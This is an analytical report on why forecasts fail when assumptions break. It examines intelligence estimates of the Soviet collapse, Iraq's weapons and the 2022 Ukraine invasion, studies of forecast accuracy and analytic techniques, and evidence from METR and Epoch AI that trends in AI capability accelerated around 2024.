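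### The argument over the CIA's Soviet record

Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981, wrote in 1991 that its official view had "missed by a mile". He said the CIA never told him that many Soviet citizens recognised a growing problem with the whole economic system. Newspapers later accused the agency of mistaking an economic wreck for an economic power.

In *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, MacEachin answered these charges with excerpts from 36 documents. In one, Turner himself told Congress in 1979 that a continued decline in Soviet growth was inevitable through most of the 1980s. A panel of outside economists also told the House intelligence committee in 1991 that nobody who read the CIA's annual reports could think the agency had described a booming economy. In June 1988, the CIA's Soviet office reported a good chance that Gorbachev would significantly cut defence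 spending without waiting for the West. That December, he announced large cuts in Soviet forces.

MacEachin admits some errors. The CIA compared the Soviet and American economies with a single ratio, at one time nearly 60%, even though its calculations in roubles and dollars differed by over 25 percentage points. It also allowed too little for the poor quality of Soviet goods. Another embarrassment was a 1987 reference book that listed East Germany as slightly richer per person than West Germany, because two groups of analysts had converted the figures into dollars by different methods. A CIA handbook published the same year, which used one method for both, showed West Germany 32% ahead.

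MacEachin ran the Soviet office for most of Gorbachev's first four years, so he was defending his own work, but the documents support him on the economy. His defence is weaker on the collapse. He writes that conditions made it inevitable that "something would happen", and that the CIA reported this, but such a forecast deserves little credit because any outcome would fit it.

Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, considers the record good and sometimes outstanding. He points out that a 1985 estimate that found no threat to Communist rule looked only five years ahead, and that the collapse came just after that. However, the passage he quotes says "over the next five years, and for the foreseeable future", so the estimate was wrong about the longer period. He also attributes a warning about a possible coup to a 1989 national estimate, but it comes from the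 September 1989 paper, which was labeled as speculative and the work of one senior analyst. The misattribution matters because the agencies' agreed estimate two months later was more optimistic.

Part of the problem was that officials interpreted the same warning differently. On 17 August 1991, two days before the coup became public, President George Bush's daily briefing said the danger was growing "that hardliners will precipitate large-scale violence". Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, considered this a clear warning. Bush recalled having no specific information on "what might happen or when". Gorbachev lacked that information too. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* adds that some White House staff knew the CIA was more pessimistic than other agencies, but senior officials who had less contact with its analysts did not.

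The CIA therefore did recognize the Soviet decline, despite the charge that it missed it, and it gave useful warning of the coup. But the agencies did not treat the end of the Soviet state as the likely outcome until 1991, and even then they expected it to take years.

### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise a war, the US intelligence agencies completed *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The estimate said that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade unless it was stopped. The agencies had high confidence that the weapons programmes were continuing. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by the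 mid-1990s.

The assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons had a strong basis. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a nuclear programme much larger than Western agencies had suspected. In 1995, Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme it had long denied. After United Nations inspectors left in 1998, there was little new evidence, but analysts continued to assume that Iraq was hiding weapons and attributed the lack of evidence to successful concealment.

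The little new evidence they had was poor. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from a defector in Germany code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. The CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were more suitable for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, had told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed the weapons. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active programme in hundreds of visits over four months.

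Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks a search would miss them half the time. One empty search should lower that probability to 82%, and five independent ones should lower it to 22%. But if the analyst assumes that Iraq can hide its weapons from any search, an empty search is equally likely whether or not they exist, and the probability stays at 90% however many searches find nothing. The real searches were not independent, because one good method of concealment could have defeated them all, so the probability should have fallen more slowly than in this example.

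In 2004, the Senate intelligence committee found that most of the main pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, and it blamed groupthink. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements on the subject.

Jervis, who also studied this failure, disagreed with part of that diagnosis in 2006. He thought the agencies had reached the most plausible conclusion from the available evidence, and that better analysis would have made them less certain without changing their minds. On this view, their error was in calibration. If they had judged that Iraq probably had chemical weapons, with a 30% chance that it had none, they would still have favoured the wrong conclusion, but Congress would have known how much they doubted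 it.

Jervis also emphasised how odd the truth was. Saddam had obstructed inspectors and endured years of sanctions, which seemed to make sense only if he had something to hide. He had given up the weapons but wanted others, especially Iran, to remain unsure. Few people had seriously considered that explanation, so in practice it belonged to the catch-all hypothesis. The CIA reviewed its own mistakes and found that analysts had taken Iraq's late and partial admissions as proof that it was still lying, as discussed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*

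The main dispute is about political pressure. Both official reviews found no evidence that officials had forced analysts to change their judgements. Paul Pillar, then the senior US intelligence officer for the Middle East, argued that the pressure was subtler, because everyone knew which conclusions the White House wanted. Porter also blames a policy climate in which people took the weapons programmes for granted. Jervis replied that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held similar beliefs. A Knesset report found that Israel's services had also failed to develop sources that could establish whether Iraq had the weapons. American politics is therefore an incomplete explanation, although it may well have contributed to the excessive confidence. The agencies released a public version of the estimate that left out most of the doubts and dissents.

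### Ukraine, 2022

From late 2021, US and British intelligence agencies warned that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Several governments, including Ukraine's, doubted the warnings. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began on 24 February 2022 and had to leave by road.

American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, but they expected Ukraine to lose quickly. Officials told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within days. Ukrainian forces held the capital, and Russia withdrew from the surrounding area at the end of March. The pre-war estimates remain largely secret, so the best evidence comes from testimony. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that March that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and called this "a bad assessment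 on my part". Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said the agencies had also done less well at predicting the Russian army's problems.

Analysts assumed that the side with far more modern weapons would soon win, though there were reasons to doubt it. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, and Western instructors had trained many of its soldiers. In a December 2021 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, half of Ukrainians said they would resist an invasion, including a third who said they would take up arms.

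French analysts made nearly the opposite mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* that they had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost, and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but they failed to predict the invasion because they assumed that President Vladimir Putin saw the cost as they did. American analysts had evidence of his intentions, so they didn't need to judge whether invading made sense.

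Two defence analysts, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, argue that Western experts seriously erred by counting Russian equipment and paying too little attention to how well the army could use it. Others think Russia came closer to success than this suggests. It had planned for a quick collapse and sent columns forward unprepared for serious fighting, and it might have taken Kyiv with a better plan. If so, a forecast that the city would probably fall was more reasonable than it looks. American warnings may also have changed the result. The CIA director, William Burns, told Ukraine's president in January that Russia planned to seize an airport outside Kyiv, and Ukrainian troops there delayed the attackers long enough to spoil the plan.

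### Framework, facts or readers?

One way to separate the causes is to ask what new information would have corrected each forecast. In August 1991, analysts already expected something like a coup, and the missing fact was its date, which one well-placed informer among the plotters could have supplied. In Iraq, even months of searches that found nothing changed few minds, so the framework was the main problem. The Soviet case also shows a failure by readers of the estimates, including a former CIA director who forgot, or had never absorbed, what he told Congress.

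The Iran failure is harder to classify as one of missing facts or of flawed assumptions. Better contacts with the opposition would have helped, but Devlin and Jervis suspected that if analysts had lost their reasons for thinking the Shah safe, they would have found others. Israel's failure in 1973 came mostly from its analysts' assumptions if Bar-Joseph is right that Israel had the report of Sadat's new policy. If he is wrong, it came partly from missing facts.

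In several cases, analysts inferred what people would do from what they had the means to do. They expected Egypt not to attack because it lacked aircraft, the Shah to use his army because it was loyal, and Ukraine to give way because Russia had more weapons. In Iraq, they instead inferred the presence of weapons from suspicious behaviour. Analysts may have relied on armies and weapons because counting them is easier than measuring willingness to fight. Their assessments of means were often correct. Devlin and Jervis note that the CIA had been right that the Iranian army would remain loyal until very late.

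These cases are famous because the forecasts failed, so they cannot show how often intelligence forecasts fail. Measuring that rate requires a set of forecasts chosen without knowing how they turned out. The cases can also mislead about the causes of failure. Suppose analysts face 100 crises, explain away some contrary evidence in all of them, and are right 90 times. A historian who studies only the ten failures will find this habit in every one and may conclude that it caused them, although it was just as common in the successes. Devlin and Jervis therefore wanted the CIA to examine its successes and false alarms as well, including cases where it had expected a government to fall and the government survived.

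## How accurate are intelligence forecasts overall, and does testing assumptions help?

Canada's strategic intelligence unit has a record of both its successful and failed forecasts. Analysts in its Middle East and Africa division gave most of their forecasts a number in internal drafts, on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, but left the numbers out of the finished reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found 2,315 unconditional forecasts in reports from March 2005 to December 2011. They excluded those without numbers, those with unclear outcomes and a few others, which left 1,514. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes.

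In 94% of cases, the analyst had been on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which splits into the three parts described earlier:

0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (variation in outcomes) = 0.074.

The analysts achieved 76% of the maximum possible resolution, which was 0.240. The best forecasters in Tetlock's study of political experts achieved about 20%.

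The analysts' stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points, measured as the square root of the calibration error. This gap arose mostly because the analysts were too cautious, especially on difficult questions and those important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that raising the odds of every forecast to the power 2.2 would have corrected much of the error. A forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes about 11 to 1, or 92%, and a forecast of 90% becomes 99%. The typical gap falls to 4.2 points, although they chose the power using the same forecasts.

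The correction would be risky if a break might be coming, because it assumes that analysts will be right as often as before. A failed forecast of 99% has a Brier score of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for a failed forecast of 90%.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the research to 3,622 forecasts. They could translate the wording of 2,013 into numbers, and these were again accurate but underconfident. Even when they treated the other 1,609 (44%), which they could not code, as forecasts of 50%, the full set was still far more accurate than guesswork. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and found the same pattern whether or not analysts had used numbers.

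### Would the average reveal a missed upheaval?

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the first Canadian study but doubted that its forecasts were as hard as those in Tetlock's earlier work, where the forecasts often looked five years ahead or more. Of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts, 59% looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year, so only about 60 looked a year or more ahead.

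Many of the forecasts also look easy. Over half had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts' probability was within 10 percentage points of the outcome. The experts rated 45% of the questions as easier, but with hindsight.

Mandel and Barnes did not count how many of the forecasts were for no change, but both of the examples they published were. In one, analysts judged that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months, and in the other, that distrust would almost certainly prevent an alliance. A forecaster who always predicted no change might have done well on such questions, and comparing the analysts with that baseline would show how much better they did, if at all.

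In a later study, they tested whether the results were good because the topics were easy. The most important judgements in the reports were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts close to 0% or 100% had less resolution than more cautious ones, which would be unexpected if analysts were sure only of easy questions. But these tests only compare forecasts within the set, so they cannot show how hard the whole set was.

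Forecasts can easily score well on average and still miss a rare upheaval. In 2011, the last year of the first study, uprisings removed the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, all in the region that the division covered. Suppose ten of the forecasts had given those rulers a 90% chance of staying in power through the year. Each would have scored 0.81, but together they would have accounted for only about 0.005 of the average score of 0.074.

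Missing major events could even improve measured calibration. Suppose analysts say 90% on 300 occasions and are right 97% of the time. They have 9 failures, but perfect calibration would produce 30. If 21 more of those forecasts had failed, the analysts would look perfectly calibrated, even if the 21 included every revolution of the period. Tetlock and Mellers write that analysts who were wrong only once, but missed World War III, should not expect public acclaim.

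### American reports and a classified market

Studies of American intelligence have found lower accuracy, and errors in the opposite direction. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 questions from 41 reports written between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports used words rather than numbers, so five experienced analysts, usually two or three per question, read them and stated the implied probabilities. The researchers compared these probabilities with prices on a classified *prediction market*, where intelligence staff bet points on the same questions.

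The table groups the probabilities into bands 20 points wide.

| Middle of band | Reports: questions | Reports: events that happened | Market: questions | Market: events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 4 | 33 | 1 |
| 30% | 29 | 1 | 35 | 4 |
| 50% | 22 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 70% | 24 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened. Using the midpoint of each forecast's band gives a Brier score of about 0.22 for the reports and about 0.14 for the market. Someone who gave every event a 0% chance would have scored 0.18, beating the reports but not the market. These analysts seem to have expected too much change.

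Some of that may come from how the researchers worded the questions. A report might warn of "widespread fighting", while the question asked whether at least 100 people would die within a week. The narrower event is less likely, so a reader who based the probability on the report's wording would tend to set it too high.

In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, Mandel (2019) objected that the readers had stated their own forecasts before reading the reports and may have substituted those for what the reports implied. Each reader's two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.52. When each reader was scored separately, the implied forecasts averaged 0.252 and the market 0.188, where lower is better. The readers' own forecasts averaged 0.194 before they read the reports, about as good as the market's, and 0.150 afterward. In Mandel's view, the study had mainly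 compared the market with five analysts who were not using it.

Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same events should be correlated anyway. A person's own guesses about Toronto's monthly temperatures will correlate with the figures they copy from a weather website, even if they copy them faithfully, because summer is warmer than winter. As a baseline, Lehner and Stastny correlated each reader's own forecasts with other readers' interpretations of the reports. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when the forecasts and interpretations came from the same reader, so they estimated that personal views explained about 12% of the variation.

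This is good evidence that the readers did not just report their own views, but weaker evidence of what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' figures differed by 50 points or more. Lehner and Stastny say they measured the reports as readers understood them, which is what matters to a policymaker, but that means poor writing could explain part of the market's lead.

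The reports in this study were also unusually badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.097, or a typical gap of 31 points. Lehner and colleagues at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, had earlier used the same approach on unclassified reports and found an error of 0.018, or 13 points, which is close to the Canadian result. Stastny and Lehner suspected that their own questions were harder.

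Officials' intuitive estimates are much less accurate than the forecasts in the Canadian reports. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 estimates. Statements that they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every estimate. The officials were giving quick answers to a survey, whereas managers and often colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts, and the analysts who wrote them had to defend them. This may explain why the Canadian forecasts erred towards caution.

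### A statistical model that stopped working so well

The CIA also paid for the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics, to build a statistical model that would identify countries at risk two years ahead. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes how they did it. They listed 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, genocides and collapses of democracy. The Iranian revolution and the end of the Soviet Union both count as episodes. They matched each of 117 episodes with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same year, then looked for the factors that best separated the unstable countries from the stable ones.

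The final model used four variables: the type of political regime, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. Regime type mattered most, and the riskiest regimes were partial democracies split into hostile factions. The model classified over 80% of cases correctly at a warning threshold where the share of unstable countries it missed equalled the share of stable countries it wrongly flagged.

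Despite the 80% figure, a warning would have only about a 7% chance of coming true, because instability was rare. It began in only 1.9% of the country-years in the data. At that rate, about three of 160 countries would become unstable in a given year. The model would flag two or three of them, along with about 31 of the 157 stable ones. A flagged country's risk would be nearly four times the average, so the warnings are useful, but a government that acted on every one would nearly always be responding to a false alarm.

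This calculation assumes that the model would do as well on all countries as it did on the matched ones. It might do better, since many countries are obviously stable. It might also do worse, because the researchers used only comparison countries that had been stable for at least seven years, which leaves out many borderline cases.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model across different periods. Its accuracy varied a lot and peaked in 1995–2004, the period the original study had used to check the model on new data. It did relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

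A small drop in accuracy could be luck, because so few countries become unstable each year. A model that catches 80% of cases on average would catch 14 or fewer out of 20 about a fifth of the time. But the research shows that passing one out-of-sample test is weak evidence that a model will keep working, because the test covers only one period. In this case, that period was the most favourable one.

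### Words for probabilities

Vague language makes all these records harder to assess, and it can mislead the people who use the forecasts. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba. The officer in charge of the review thought the odds of success were about 30%, but President Kennedy read in the written advice that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouraging. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed within three days.

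Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had already run into this problem in 1951, when his office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent meant about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed a standard list of phrases with a numerical range for each, but many analysts resisted it.

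US agencies now have such a list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis. The 2015 version gives seven levels of likelihood, with a choice of two terms for each.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
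| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive tells analysts not to mix its two columns of terms, and to keep probability separate from *confidence*, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. It also tells them to state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what would follow if it were wrong and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgement.

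A scale helps only if readers know it. Mandel and Irwin found that forecasts lost substantial accuracy when readers interpreted the words for themselves. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Without guidance, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66%, while a table that readers had to click on barely helped.

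The wide bands are also a problem when a framework is beginning to fail, because an analyst can double the estimated chance of a coup from 22% to 44% and still call it "unlikely."

### Checking assumptions and weighing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a set of procedures called *structured analytic techniques*, many of which aim to expose assumptions before they cause a failure. The simplest is the *key assumptions check*:

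1. Write down the current conclusion.
2. List everything, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold.
3. Ask of each assumption why it should be true, and when it might not be.
4. Keep the ones that the conclusion really depends on, and decide what evidence would show that they had failed.

A CIA handbook illustrates this with the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002, when the police were looking for a lone gunman in a white van. The killers were two people in a blue car. Checking those assumptions might have stopped investigators from ruling out other vehicles so early, though it would not have revealed that there were two killers or that their car was blue.

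Few experiments have tested this technique. In 2016, researchers at RAND compared intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. The researchers did not show that these reports were more accurate, and analysts who choose to use such techniques may be more open-minded to begin with.

Researchers have done more to test *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence, then mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They drop evidence that fits every explanation equally well, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, report the alternatives, and list future events that would change their minds. The example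 below concerns an army gathering near a border.

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops move to the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The army sends blood supplies forward | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The army has not called up its reserves | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The table shows that the troop movements, however alarming, do not help to distinguish the explanations. Each explanation has one item against it, so counting items produces a tie even if some are stronger evidence than others. Suppose the blood supplies are ten times as likely before an attack as before an exercise, while the lack of a call-up is only 1.5 times as likely before an exercise. If the two are independent, together they favour an attack by 10/1.5, or nearly 7 to 1. Heuer warned analysts not to rely on the table alone for the answer,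 but he did not include a calculation like this. The method also cannot favour an explanation that nobody has listed, such as Saddam Hussein's pretence that he might still have weapons.

The trials have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts recently trained in the method with others from the same intake without that training. The trained group judged the usefulness of evidence better, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In an experiment with 50 analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that those assigned to the method often skipped steps, and that its effect on confirmation bias was mixed. Martha Whitesmith found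 no significant benefit in another experiment published in 2019.

These trials used short, artificial problems for which the researchers supplied the explanations. They are good evidence that the method does not reliably improve probability estimates on such tasks. They are weaker evidence on whether the method helps a team consider an explanation it would otherwise have ignored, which is what analysts would need after their model of a domain breaks down.

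### Arguing the other side

In *devil's advocacy*, a manager asks someone to attack the accepted view. The advocate picks out its most vulnerable assumptions, looks for evidence that they are wrong, and presents the best case for a different conclusion. Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to do this after the surprise attack of 1973, but was surprised again in 2023.

Experiments on business decisions are more encouraging. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of them found that groups generally did better with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone assigned to disagree. People facing an assigned advocate tended to think of more arguments for their original view. Neither result is about forecasting, but together they suggest that an agency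 should protect its real dissenters before it appoints devil's advocates.

The best-known attempt to use real dissenters was the Team B exercise of 1976. Critics had accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet nuclear forces, and George H. W. Bush, then its director, agreed to a competition. Government analysts wrote the annual estimate, while three panels of outsiders received the same secret material and wrote their own reports on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic aims. The two sides then debated, and the government analysts could revise their estimate.

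The panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, had the greatest impact. It accused the CIA of *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and said that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to fight and win one. The CIA's assumption was reasonable to challenge, but the panel's members had been chosen for their more pessimistic views, and they made assumptions of their own. When they found no sign that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, they suggested that it might already have deployed one. They also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many.

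Pipes and other defenders argued that the panel had understood Soviet military doctrine better than the CIA did. Even if they were right, the panel's forecasts of weapons were too high. A 1989 CIA review found the same fault in the official forecasts, with every main estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstating how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. A fair test of the agency's assumptions would also have needed a panel that thought the official estimates were too alarming.

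### Training and arithmetic

Simpler measures have better experimental support. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. In the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, less than an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' Brier scores by roughly 6% to 11%. After their analysts had given their probabilities, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's figures so that they added up correctly and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

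It is less certain whether such measures would help after a break. Averaging cannot remove an assumption that everyone shares, and training people to be less confident helps only if they are overconfident. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, criticise intelligence agencies for warning analysts about overconfidence while ignoring underconfidence. Such a warning would probably have made the Canadian division's forecasts worse.

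## Have trends in AI capability already broken?

By early 2026, the best-known trend in AI capability was about twice as steep as when METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, first published it in March 2025. Most of the evidence suggests a real break, which probably came with a new way of training models in 2024. But METR has also changed its tasks, and the newest models solve so many of the older tasks that their scores have become very uncertain.

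### Two scales for AI capability

A *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, can measure progress only for a while. Early models fail nearly everything on it. Once later models pass nearly everything, scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. Forecasters mostly rely on two scales that avoid this problem.

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR builds it. The version in use for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, which a program could score automatically. Software engineers attempted each task against the clock, typically about four times, and METR averaged the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid human times and used an expert's figure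 instead. Each AI then attempted the tasks, usually several times, and METR fitted a curve to its results:

log odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time).

Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. It completes 80% of 15-minute tasks (odds of 4 to 1), 67% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR doesn't count the time the AI takes, so the model may finish a task much faster or slower than the task's stated length.

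The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. A model with capability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where s reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

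Take two benchmarks with s equal to 1. A model that scores 50% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one shows that they are one unit apart. If an older model has taken only the easier benchmark and scored 27%, and a newer one has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50%, the newer model is two units more capable, although the two have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once in this way. (The published index uses the same method with different units.)

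The fit used no information about release dates, yet the best models' capability rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. Capability also closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals, and a steeper line to faster doubling.

Both scales reduce a model to one number, which hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the ECI method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images.

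### Epoch AI's test for a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of progress for a change of pace: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch compared eight curves for each measure. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

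A more flexible curve nearly always fits the past better, so Epoch judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the test. This method, called *expanding-window cross-validation*, imitates the situation of a forecaster at the time.

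Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictor across those three was two straight lines, one for *reasoning models* and one for all other models. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long stretch of text before they answer, and OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. In econometric terms, this looks like a location shift, because the average growth rate changed.

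Several other curves that bend upwards fit individual measures nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress jumped to a new steady pace or is still accelerating. The cause is also uncertain, because within a few months companies began to use more computing power when models answer questions and expanded *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. Epoch uses "reasoning" as a rough label for both changes.

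Epoch also chose the dividing line with hindsight, which is the problem Hansen described in testing for a break at the 1974 oil shock. This is less worrying because curves without a dividing line succeed.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch may also have missed a break, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared.

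Epoch cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Companies have targeted both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### From seven months to less than four

METR's original data showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks and warned that the trend depended somewhat on the choice of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the revised data, estimated that recent growth was about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

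A trend that grows tenfold each year doubles every 3.6 months. The table compares the longest horizons METR had measured with two steady trends that start from one hour in March 2025. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

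| Date | Longest 50% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| November 2025 (Opus 4.5) | About 5 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.7 hours |
| February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | About 12 hours | 3.0 hours | 8.3 hours |
| May 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Roughly 16 hours | 4.0 hours | 15 hours |

The seven-month trend had plainly failed by February 2026.

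Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch's caution still applies, because these tasks are new and there is no earlier record to show whether progress on them ever sped up.

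### Breaks in the measurement

Any bend in these trends could come partly from the tests. Most of the original time-horizon tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is close to or beyond the length of those tasks, so METR has to extrapolate.

Suppose the longest tasks in a set are ten that take 16 hours each, and again the odds of success halve with each doubling of length. If a model solves five of the ten, its horizon is 16 hours. If it solves eight, its horizon is 64 hours, a fourfold difference due to three tasks that could easily go either way.

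This is roughly what happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The human completion times for long tasks were also uncertain, since METR had measured only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

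Opus 4.6 was still a real improvement. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks that would take people over eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Even the bottom of the interval around its estimate was well above the three hours the old trend implied.

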